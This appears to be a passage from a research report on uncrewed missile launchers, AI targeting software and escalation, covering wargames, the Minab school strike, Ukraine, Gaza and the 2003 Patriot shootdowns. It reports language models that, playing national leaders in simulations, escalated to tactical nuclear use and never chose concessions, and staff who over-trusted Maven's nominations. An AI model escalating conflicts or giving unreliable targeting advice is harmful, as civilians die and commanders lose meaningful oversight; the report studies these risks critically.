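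Nearly all the experiments present a person with a case and ask for a judgment. In a headquarters, software may already have selected which cases the person sees. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this filtering from ordinary automation bias, in which the commander sees several options and gives too much weight to the recommended one. In the illustration above, the software missed five launchers, and no reviewer could have found them by checking its 293 nominations. Kahn and colleagues could not test for this kind of error because their participants always answered before the advice arrived.

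Finally, a real nomination passes through several people, as in the strike on the valley, and together they may catch a mistake that one would miss. But if the first person accepts the software's label and the others see only "identification confirmed", the later reviews add very little, and each person may feel safer because the others have looked. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with whole teams. Researchers could give one team the original evidence at every stage and another only the previous person's conclusion, then count how many cranes each team attacks.

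## Wargames and models of escalation

A strike that goes as planned can still make a war bigger. Even if a missile destroys the right launcher and hurts no bystanders, the other side may respond by hitting a port or an airfield. Strategists call this escalation, the growth of a conflict in intensity or area. They call a crisis stable when neither side thinks it would gain much by attacking first.

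No two major powers have fought each other with uncrewed long-range launchers. Arguments about how these weapons would affect a crisis therefore rest on simple calculations, wargames, simulations with language models, and the reactions of China and Russia to American missiles near their borders.

### Launchers that survive a first attack

An army that expects to lose its missiles in the enemy's first attack has a reason to fire them first. If most of the missiles would survive, the army can wait to find out whether a warning of attack is real, and the enemy gains less by attacking. Uncrewed launchers might survive more often because an army can spread them widely and leave them in places where it wouldn't leave soldiers.

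Suppose an army has 16 launchers, and each has the same chance of surviving, independently of the others.

| | 30% survival | 70% survival |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers expected to survive | About 5 (4.8) | About 11 (11.2) |
| Launchers expected to be lost | About 11 | About 5 |
| Chance that three or fewer survive | 25% | Under 0.01% |
| Soldiers lost, if each launcher has a crew of three who die with it | About 34 | About 14 |

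At 30 per cent survival, the army loses about 11 launchers by waiting, and a cautious commander would also worry about the one-in-four chance of having almost none left. At 70 per cent, it loses about five by waiting. If the launchers are uncrewed, the last row falls to zero in both cases, and a government that has lost only trucks may find it easier to hold back.

Both survival rates are assumptions. None of the trials of uncrewed launchers measured how much harder they are to find and destroy than a HIMARS. The enemy may also destroy all 16 at once if it learns to recognise their radio signals or finds a fault in their shared software. A 30 per cent chance of losing all of them and a 70 per cent chance of losing none also gives an average of about 11 survivors, but a commander can't rely on that average.

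An enemy could also stop the surviving launchers from firing by jamming their orders, so the commander might feel pressure to fire before the links fail, even if the launchers are safe.

### Why the other side may feel less safe

A launcher that is safe from attack can still threaten the enemy's forces. The Army wants PrSM partly to destroy missile launchers, so an opponent within its range has a reason to fire its own missiles early. The stabilising argument is strongest when both sides' launchers are likely to survive, and long-range missiles with good targeting software make their survival less likely.

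Hiding launchers can cause alarm. In a 2014 simulation for the US Department of Defense, the Chinese side moved its nuclear DF-31 missiles out of their garrison to protect them. The American side took this as a deliberate show of resolve and sent ballistic missile submarines out of port. China then sent out its own submarines, this time intending a signal, but the Americans missed it because they received no intelligence about the submarines. An army that disperses uncrewed launchers in a crisis could cause the same misunderstanding.

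Machines are also easier to risk than people, a problem the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg called moral hazard in a talk reported in *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026). A government might put an uncrewed launcher on an exposed island where it would hesitate to send a crew, and so start a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided.

An opponent who detects a launch may not know what the missile carries. Dark Eagle has a conventional warhead, but the command that controls its use also controls nuclear weapons. The opponent also may not know whether a person ordered the launch. If a crewed launcher fires, someone in the cab at least took part. A false order or a software fault is a more believable explanation if the launcher is uncrewed, and a government that fired deliberately could use that explanation as an excuse.

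A fast targeting chain leaves less time to reconsider a strike. If software and staff need only a few minutes to find a target and approve an attack on it, and a PrSM lands about four minutes after launch, political leaders may not learn of the strike until after the missile lands.

These arguments mostly assume that uncertainty makes leaders more dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* criticises much of the writing on AI and nuclear risk for making strong negative assumptions of this kind. A leader who doesn't know who ordered a launch might wait to find out, particularly if her own missiles could survive an attack while she waits.

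### Launchers in Japan and a cancelled plan for Germany

US forces placed NMESIS, the Marines' uncrewed anti-ship launcher, on the Japanese island of Yonaguni during the exercise Keen Sword in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Japan and US Deploy Missile Systems Near Taiwan During Drills*. Yonaguni is 110 kilometres from Taiwan. Japan also took its new Type-25 missile, which has a range of about 1,000 kilometres, out of its garrison for the first time. The Straits Times' *Japan deploys long-range missiles for joint US military drill* (2026) reports that there was no live firing.

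Japan could fire long-range missiles once it determines that an enemy has begun an attack, even before it suffers any damage. The Straits Times' *Japan deploys long-range missile launcher during major drill with US* (2026) reports fears that a misjudgment would make such a strike pre-emptive. Software that wrongly reported enemy launch preparations could contribute to that misjudgment.

The loudest protests have been about Typhon, which the US Army brought to the island of Kyushu for another exercise in September. Russia sent Japan a protest note on 3 September, according to Global Times' *Japan’s deployment of Typhon missile system another example of Japan’s accelerated remilitarization* (2026). China also sent a note and called Typhon a "strategic offensive weapon", according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to stop any attempt at "remilitarization* (2026). Russia also demanded the launchers'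 removal, but the plan was to store them at an American base in Japan from mid-October, The Insider's *Russia demands removal of of U.S. Typhon missile systems from Japan* (2026) reports. A commentary in Chinese state media, Global Times' *US Typhon turns Okinawa into missile outpost*, called this "exercise then retention" and said the launchers could be used for pre-emptive strikes.

Both governments would probably have complained about any new American missile nearby, so their protests are weaker evidence of fear than changes in their own forces. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that Russia ended its self-imposed moratorium on deploying ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in 2025, after warning that Typhon's presence in the Philippines would lead to this. But the United States had left the 1987 missile treaty over a cruise missile that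 Russia had developed, and NATO had never accepted the moratorium, so Russia may have been looking for a reason to drop it.

In 2024 the United States announced that it would station long-range missiles in Germany. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Deploy Intermediate-Range Missiles in Germany* reports that an American official said at the time that Washington was explaining to Russia why some limits would suit both sides. The Irish Times' *US move on long-range missiles creates problems for Europe* (2026) reports that Washington dropped the plan in May 2026 because of a quarrel between President Trump and Chancellor Friedrich Merz over the Iran war. Analysts expected Moscow to welcome the decision. Because the cancellation was not part of an agreement, it gives little indication of whether Russia would have accepted limits in return.

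These protests concern the range and location of Typhon, a crewed launcher, so they don't show whether removing the crew would worry Beijing or Moscow more.

### What happened when people played

The best-known wargame on autonomous forces and escalation is reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), published by RAND, an American research institute. The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia. Human players represented China, the United States and US allies, all with large numbers of autonomous systems. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, describes the players' moves.

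China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which made no sense to the American players. When this failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. China then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, killing more people, and the fleets withdrew. The American players said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

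RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. But in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, the most violent steps look like deliberate retaliation. China seems to have treated attacks on machines as a low-risk form of pressure until its opponents replied by killing people. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, but China only watched when the United States and Japan set their missile defences to fully autonomous.

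RAND considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. An uncrewed launcher that fires only on a soldier's command fits this arrangement. The United States and Japan came closest to it in the game, but they sank the submarine. One game can't separate the effect of the arrangement from the choices of the particular players. RAND also suggested that crewed forces may deter better, perhaps because a government that puts its soldiers at risk looks more committed.

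In a more controlled test, described in *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost a drone, and three had lost a similar plane with its crew of four. All three teams that lost the crewed plane recommended military strikes, and none of the drone teams did. If the crew made no difference, the chance that the three teams choosing strikes would be exactly these three is 1 in 35. A separate survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

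This is the best evidence that losing a machine provokes less retaliation than losing people. But a launcher differs from that drone, which was unarmed and flying near a disputed border. A launcher carries missiles and may be parked in an allied country, where destroying it could kill local people and would be an attack on that country's soil. The teams also had no live opponent. One drone team threatened to use force if there were further attacks, but the game ended before anyone could test the threat.

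Other human games are less relevant to launchers:

- CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports games from 2023, run as a randomised trial, in which a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategies. They bear mainly on how leaders plan.
- Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) describes a two-day game with three teams, which included former officials, about uncrewed submarines in a war over Taiwan. The submarines were useful but not decisive. The game was mostly about their military value.
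- A game at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, dealt with encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft. Existing rules require precautions such as human lookouts, which an empty ship can't provide, Breaking Defense reports. This would matter for missile launchers on uncrewed ships.

### Language models as national leaders

In another kind of simulation, language models play national leaders. The models don't have to find, move or fire launchers, so these studies are relevant to the advice a leader might get from AI rather than to the weapons.

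Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2024. As *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, five language models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to war, over 14 simulated days. All were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear, and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies.

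In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Claude crossed Payne's threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

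GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline was a known last turn, after which a losing side had no chance to recover, and it didn't give the models less time to think. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios. The result therefore doesn't show that fast weapons would make models more aggressive.

Payne's simulation also occasionally replaced a model's action with a more violent one, without telling the opponent that this was an accident. GPT-5.2's only two full-scale nuclear attacks happened this way, although it had already chosen extreme actions both times. These accidents are closer to the problem with uncrewed launchers. If a fault made a launcher fire a missile, the country it hit would also see the attack without knowing it was an accident.

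*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. The benchmark put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, as multiple-choice questions. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but chose to threaten nuclear force in 8 to 22 per cent.

Some of the gap may come from differences in counting between the two studies. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of its turns, independently each time, would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. One that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its turns would do so at least once in about 74 per cent of games. Payne's tactical threshold also includes every higher step on the scale, including threats of a strategic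 strike, so the 74 per cent figure may be the fairer comparison.

The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an officer who asked only once would not see. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), though part of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier test, not limited to nuclear decisions, in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

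League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the rules of the game cause much of the escalation. The two researchers, from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Each version was run only a few times, which is too few to establish the result but enough to justify a larger experiment. The result is consistent with the others, since Payne's games also had winners and losers.

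### How far a game can predict a crisis

Wargames with a few players can reveal possibilities that planners have missed, such as a blockade that the other side doesn't understand, but planners can't use them to estimate the odds of a war. Lin-Greenberg, whose games were more carefully controlled than most, writes that wargames "are not predictive". Players know that nobody will die, and games encourage them to act when a real government might wait. According to a presentation from Connections UK, a wargaming conference, players also often act out stereotypes or choose extreme moves to see what happens.

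Repeated wargames with human players can support a narrower conclusion about one cause. Lin-Greenberg's games make it reasonable to expect that, other things being equal, a government will retaliate less for a lost machine than for a lost crew. They don't show whether uncrewed launchers would make war less likely overall, because governments may also take more risks with them. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, from the MIT Security Studies Program, reports Lin-Greenberg's later finding that drones have widened the range of situations in which leaders use force, but that the clashes don't necessarily escalate.

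Researchers can run thousands of games with language models, but more runs only measure the same model more precisely, and any bias it learned in training will affect every run. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, which suggests that the model was repeating history instead of responding to the game. Such simulations are poor evidence of what a president would do. They are more useful for testing a model that a staff plans to consult, provided that the test uses the same version, instructions and documents that the staff will use.

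A wargame can be useful even if its forecast is wrong. In 1983 the American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked its participants. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game contributed to a shift in US policy away from the belief that nuclear escalation could be controlled.

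## What wars and accident investigations show

Combat exposes weapons and staffs to problems that test ranges leave out, such as signal jamming and civilians living beside a target. But armed forces rarely publish their investigations of recent strikes, so outsiders rely largely on unnamed officials who talk to reporters. The fullest official findings about automated fires are more than 20 years old and concern Patriot, an American air-defence missile that killed three airmen on its own side in 2003.

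### The opening of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg News investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. By 11 March they had hit 5,500, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is about 400 a day after the first day.

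Staffs had prepared the first day's targets beforehand, so we can't tell from the number of strikes how long anyone spent on each decision. But officials involved in a later Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise the target list.

Israel and the United States divided their targets in Iran. Israel struck missile launch sites in the west, while the United States attacked launch sites and naval targets in the south, according to Stewart and Ali in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*.

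Investigators have linked two kinds of long-range missile to civilian deaths on the first day. Tomahawks hit a school in Minab. In Lamerd, also in the south, Precision Strike Missiles (PrSMs) scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes, killing 22 civilians, according to UN-appointed experts cited in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. US Central Command denied the Lamerd strike in March, saying its forces had launched no strikes into the city that day. If the experts are right, Lamerd is an early example of PrSM use in combat. Precision does not necessarily protect civilians, because a missile that scatters pellets can land exactly on its coordinates and still kill people well away from them.

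Central Command chose targets with the help of Maven. Anthropic's Claude was part of the system, although President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it only hours before the bombing. Reports differ on what the two programs did:

- The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them. The Guardian added that it recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises both reports.
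- The Wall Street Journal reported that Claude helped with "target identification" and with simulating battles, according to The Business Times' *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026).
- The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

These reports are compatible if Claude flagged places and other parts of the process turned some into target nominations. No official has publicly explained how the work was divided, and The Business Times points out that nobody is obliged to. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he didn't know what part Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026), and a company can't correct a model's mistakes in war if it never learns what the model did.

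### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). A wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Satellite images show that the school's own walls and entrances were finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. A Reuters investigation found that the school had also run a website for years (Aaj TV, *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence*).

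The missiles hit on a Saturday morning, when between 170 and 264 pupils were present, according to Just Security. Bloomberg reports two Tomahawks, while Just Security reports three missiles. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified victims by name and reconstructed their family trees. It counted at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and 95 wounded. Bloomberg reports that at least 123 children were killed.

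Iranian officials have given higher totals, the highest being at least 175. A journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* objected in March that only sources linked to the Iranian government had confirmed any figure, and asked what boys were doing in a girls' school. Reuters has since offered a likely answer. A boys' school had its own website, and the classroom posters in one of its photographs resemble those in a video taken after the strike. Airwars' list of names makes it unlikely that Iran invented most of the deaths, but it doesn't establish the exact number.

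### How a school stayed on the target list

The error seems to have begun years before the war. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US armed forces with intelligence on foreign militaries, still labelled the building a military target because it had once been part of the base. Central Command officers used this outdated data to produce the coordinates, according to a New York Times account of the preliminary findings, cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). The New York Times also reports that the agency had focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy.

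At least one analyst noticed the change and, Bloomberg reports, made notes on the site as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database that planners use. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list when planning began, so someone entered the site into Maven with its old label. Maven then listed it as a recommended target for the first day.

The Pentagon also had staff who looked for civilians near targets, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their number by roughly 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The teams did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and Bloomberg's sources could not say whether it would have raised doubts about the site.

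A UN fact-finding mission gave a partly different account in September. It reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified that intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true, since the old label would explain why the building looked like a legitimate target and the report of a commander would explain why it seemed an urgent one. This is a guess, and the Pentagon has published nothing that would confirm it.

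| Account | Where it comes from | Step of the targeting chain that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The label was out of date | Preliminary Pentagon findings, through the press | Fix: nobody established what the building now was |
| An analyst's note never reached the main database | Officials who spoke to Bloomberg | Before the chain began, in the upkeep of target records |
| Nobody verified a report about a commander | UN mission | Fix, and validation in the "target" step |
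| Staff relied too much on Maven | Officials who spoke to Bloomberg | Validation |
| Civilian-harm specialists were left out | Officials who spoke to Bloomberg | The estimate of harm to civilians |
| The attack may have been deliberate | Al Jazeera | None, because the decision itself would be the wrong |

In all these accounts, the missiles went where people had sent them. The UN experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company but has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it was "almost definitely" a strike on given coordinates. A launcher would have fired at the same place with or without a crew in its cab. The operators could have redirected a Tomahawk only if someone had been watching the target and recognised that something was wrong.

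Al Jazeera (2026) argued that the pattern of strikes raised the question of whether the attack on the school was deliberate. The accuracy of the hit doesn't settle this, because a crew with an outdated label would hit the building just as accurately. The UN mission didn't go as far, but it found that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. It considered this a war crime and worse than negligence.

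### Software's part in the mistake

Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Semafor that humans were responsible for the school strike (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti, 2026). According to Military Times' summary, they pointed to outdated data that people had curated and fed to Maven. They are probably right about how the school was mislabeled, since there is no public evidence that an algorithm mistook an image of it for a barracks.

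But software can contribute to a mistake without originating it. The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. If both statements are accurate, those staff were relying on a check that nobody had promised to make. A notice beside each target giving the date a person last confirmed what it was might have corrected that belief.

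Speed may also have mattered. Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, and investigators told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of that work to several minutes. But the building had been mislabeled for years before there was any time pressure, so a slower staff that trusted the same database could also have approved it as a target.

Supporters of AI can fairly argue that better automated checks might have saved the school. Its walls were visible in satellite images and its website was public, so a program that compared old and new images, or searched for schools near each set of coordinates, would have had a good chance of catching the error. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some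 anomalies, but the person did not say how many errors it had missed.

A check of this kind takes little staff time, even if it often raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 valid targets, people would have 50 extra cases to examine, which would take 25 hours at half an hour each. The greater danger is that staff would treat the absence of a warning as proof that a site was safe to attack, as some apparently did before the function existed.

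People could also have done the checking. Comparing 1,000 sites with recent images and public maps, at 20 minutes each, would take about 333 hours, or one working day for 42 people. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer, told Reuters that the lesson was to review target lists periodically. Such reviews would have required staff and an order, but no new technology.

### The unpublished investigation

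Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. In early March a preliminary review reached the same conclusion, and Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, then said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

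The same month, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. By September, officials said the main report had been nearly complete for several months.

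In mid-October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. The House draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate draft also calls for its release. In early December, Congress was still negotiating the bill and the Pentagon had not published the report.

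The United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility when the UN mission reported. By June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base, according to Airwars. The White House dismissed the mission's report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The findings aren't legally binding, but courts could use them.

### Ukraine and Russia

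The war in Ukraine offers better evidence than Iran on whether guided weapons reach their targets. Daniel Patt, an American defence analyst, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after Russian jammers had adapted. That drop means a gun crew needs about 17 shells for each hit, up from between one and two. The shells hadn't changed, so hit rates measured on a test range without jamming may not hold in combat.

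Jamming is also the main reason both armies want guidance that takes over near the target. The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by hand using a video feed. The signal often fails in the last stretch, when the drone drops low and nears the enemy's jammers. A drone with terminal guidance is still semi-autonomous. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it even after the video feed is lost.

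Kateryna Bondar reported in a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that such guidance raised the success rate from between 10 and 20 per cent to around 70 or 80 per cent. If each drone succeeds independently, a unit needs ten drones for at least an 80 per cent chance of a hit at a 15 per cent success rate, but only two at 75 per cent. The improvement is plausible, but the figures don't come from a trial in which the same pilots attacked the same targets with and without the software. The baseline also varies. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, so 20 to 40 per cent reached them without such guidance.

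Ukraine has used propeller-driven drones to strike Russian oil refineries 1,000 kilometres or more away. A source close to the programme told CNN in April 2024 that each drone carried a computer with satellite and terrain data so it could navigate despite jamming. Refineries suit this method because they are large and don't move.

Russia has sent large numbers of Shahed drones, an Iranian design, at Ukrainian cities and power stations. CSIS estimated in early 2025 that slightly fewer than one in ten hit its target. If each drone cost $35,000, Russia paid about $350,000 per hit, less than the price of many missiles. A weapon that usually fails can therefore still be worth buying, though the drones that fail come down away from their targets.

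Claims of success need the same care. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at air bases. The service said it had hit 41 aircraft. US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Pilots controlled the drones remotely, and the service said that software took over if the signal failed. The operation was a major success even on the lower estimate, but it is not known how much the software contributed.

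Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and choose targets without a pilot, which would make it an autonomous weapon. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, but the agency based it on captured wreckage, which is better evidence than a manufacturer's advertising. It isn't known how often the V2U picked the right target.

American weapons have also done worse in Ukraine than their makers hoped. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Anduril's Altius drones had crashed or missed their targets there, and that Ukraine's security service had stopped using them in 2024. Anduril answered that failures are a normal part of developing weapons, which is reasonable if it has fixed the faults. The US Army's Long Range Precision Munition is based on the Altius, so its successful firings in Morocco are less reassuring than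 they would be for a design that had never been used in combat.

Ukraine also puts machine guns and explosives on small uncrewed ground vehicles. In December 2024 its Khartiia brigade announced an attack near Kharkiv that used only ground robots and drones. The use of these vehicles is the closest thing to combat experience with uncrewed launchers, and it supports the claim that soldiers can drive and fire a weapon remotely while an enemy tries to stop them. But the vehicles are small, slow and cheap, and their operators usually fire at something they can see through a camera. The brigades also choose which videos to publish, so outsiders see more successes than failures.

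### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's army has used software to nominate large numbers of targets in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a program called Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man. The officers said the army knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, which would be up to 3,700 people if the rate held for the whole list. Another program, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike.

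The army replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently under the law of war. The two sides conflict most directly on what analysts did. Neither the army's rule nor the accounts of six unnamed officers can establish what happened across the entire army. Records of how long analysts spent on each name would help settle the question, but the army hasn't released any.

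### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them by features such as speed, height and flight path. A person must order each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless somebody stops it. American crews took Patriot to the invasion of Iraq mainly to shoot down ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later judged that it had done this well.

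On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed it was heading for them and shot it down, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in May 2004. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats rather than to spot false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding traffic.

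The Tornado also failed to identify itself. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers a coded radio query. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. The battery could also have tried a simpler query, but nobody had loaded the codes for it.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had followed their procedures, and it is hard to blame them for firing when a system they had learned to trust showed a missile about to hit them.

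The following day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who helped to write the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, reconstructs the sequence in his book *Army of None* (2018). Crews were keeping their launchers on standby because of the earlier accident. When a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning that they should prepare. But the system was in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher can fire by itself. One fired, and the missile hit White's aircraft. The standby precaution had helped to cause this accident, because nobody had thought through what the order to "ready" would do in automatic mode.

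The Defense Science Board's January 2005 summary found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust the software. That might suit a heavy missile attack, but it was a poor match for Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Patriot's two wrongful shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 flights. Few machines are that reliable, but the error rate was still too high when friendly flights so heavily outnumbered enemy missiles.

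The board asked for more operator control, better IFF and better links between batteries and the rest of the force. The US Army altered Patriot's software and displays, and asked John Hawley, a psychologist at its research laboratory, to study the crews. Hawley criticised their "unwarranted and uncritical trust" in automation. In a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security, he was still warning that the Army had done more to improve the equipment than to train people to supervise it.

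### From aircraft to targets on the ground

Several of these lessons apply to long-range strikes on land. An army that searches a country for a few mobile launchers will see far more lorries than launchers, just as Patriot crews encountered far more friendly aircraft than missiles. Classification rules should fit where the army is fighting, and somebody has to revise them when it moves. Crews need to practise on false alarms. Engineers should also test orders and modes together, especially for the US Army's planned uncrewed launcher, which is meant to carry both Tomahawks and Patriot interceptors.

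Other parts of the Patriot experience don't apply to strikes on ground targets. Patriot crews were defending themselves and had seconds to act, whereas the building in Minab had stood in the same place for years and would have been there the next day. A commander who wants to strike a parked missile launcher may have only minutes, but can usually let it go if the evidence is weak, while a Patriot crew that holds its fire may be dead a minute later. The case for letting a machine fire first is therefore much weaker for strikes on ground targets.

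Waiting is also less useful with buildings than with aircraft, because a misclassified aircraft keeps moving and its movements may reveal the mistake. A wrong label on a building stays wrong until a person or a program looks again. Civilians on the ground also have no equivalent of IFF. A school can't answer a coded query, so it depends on a no-strike list that somebody else has to keep up to date.

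### Why combat evidence is hard to read

Even a finished investigation may not be published. On 1 March 2026 an undetected Iranian attack drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. The Army never officially published its report, which is nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted. CBS News obtained a copy and described it in *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The report concluded that "[e]very effort was made" to prevent deaths, but survivors said the post had not been fortified against drones, and one of them, a major, complained to Congress that commanders had ignored warnings. Outsiders should expect even less clarity about an attack on Iranians, since the Army and its own soldiers disagree about this one.

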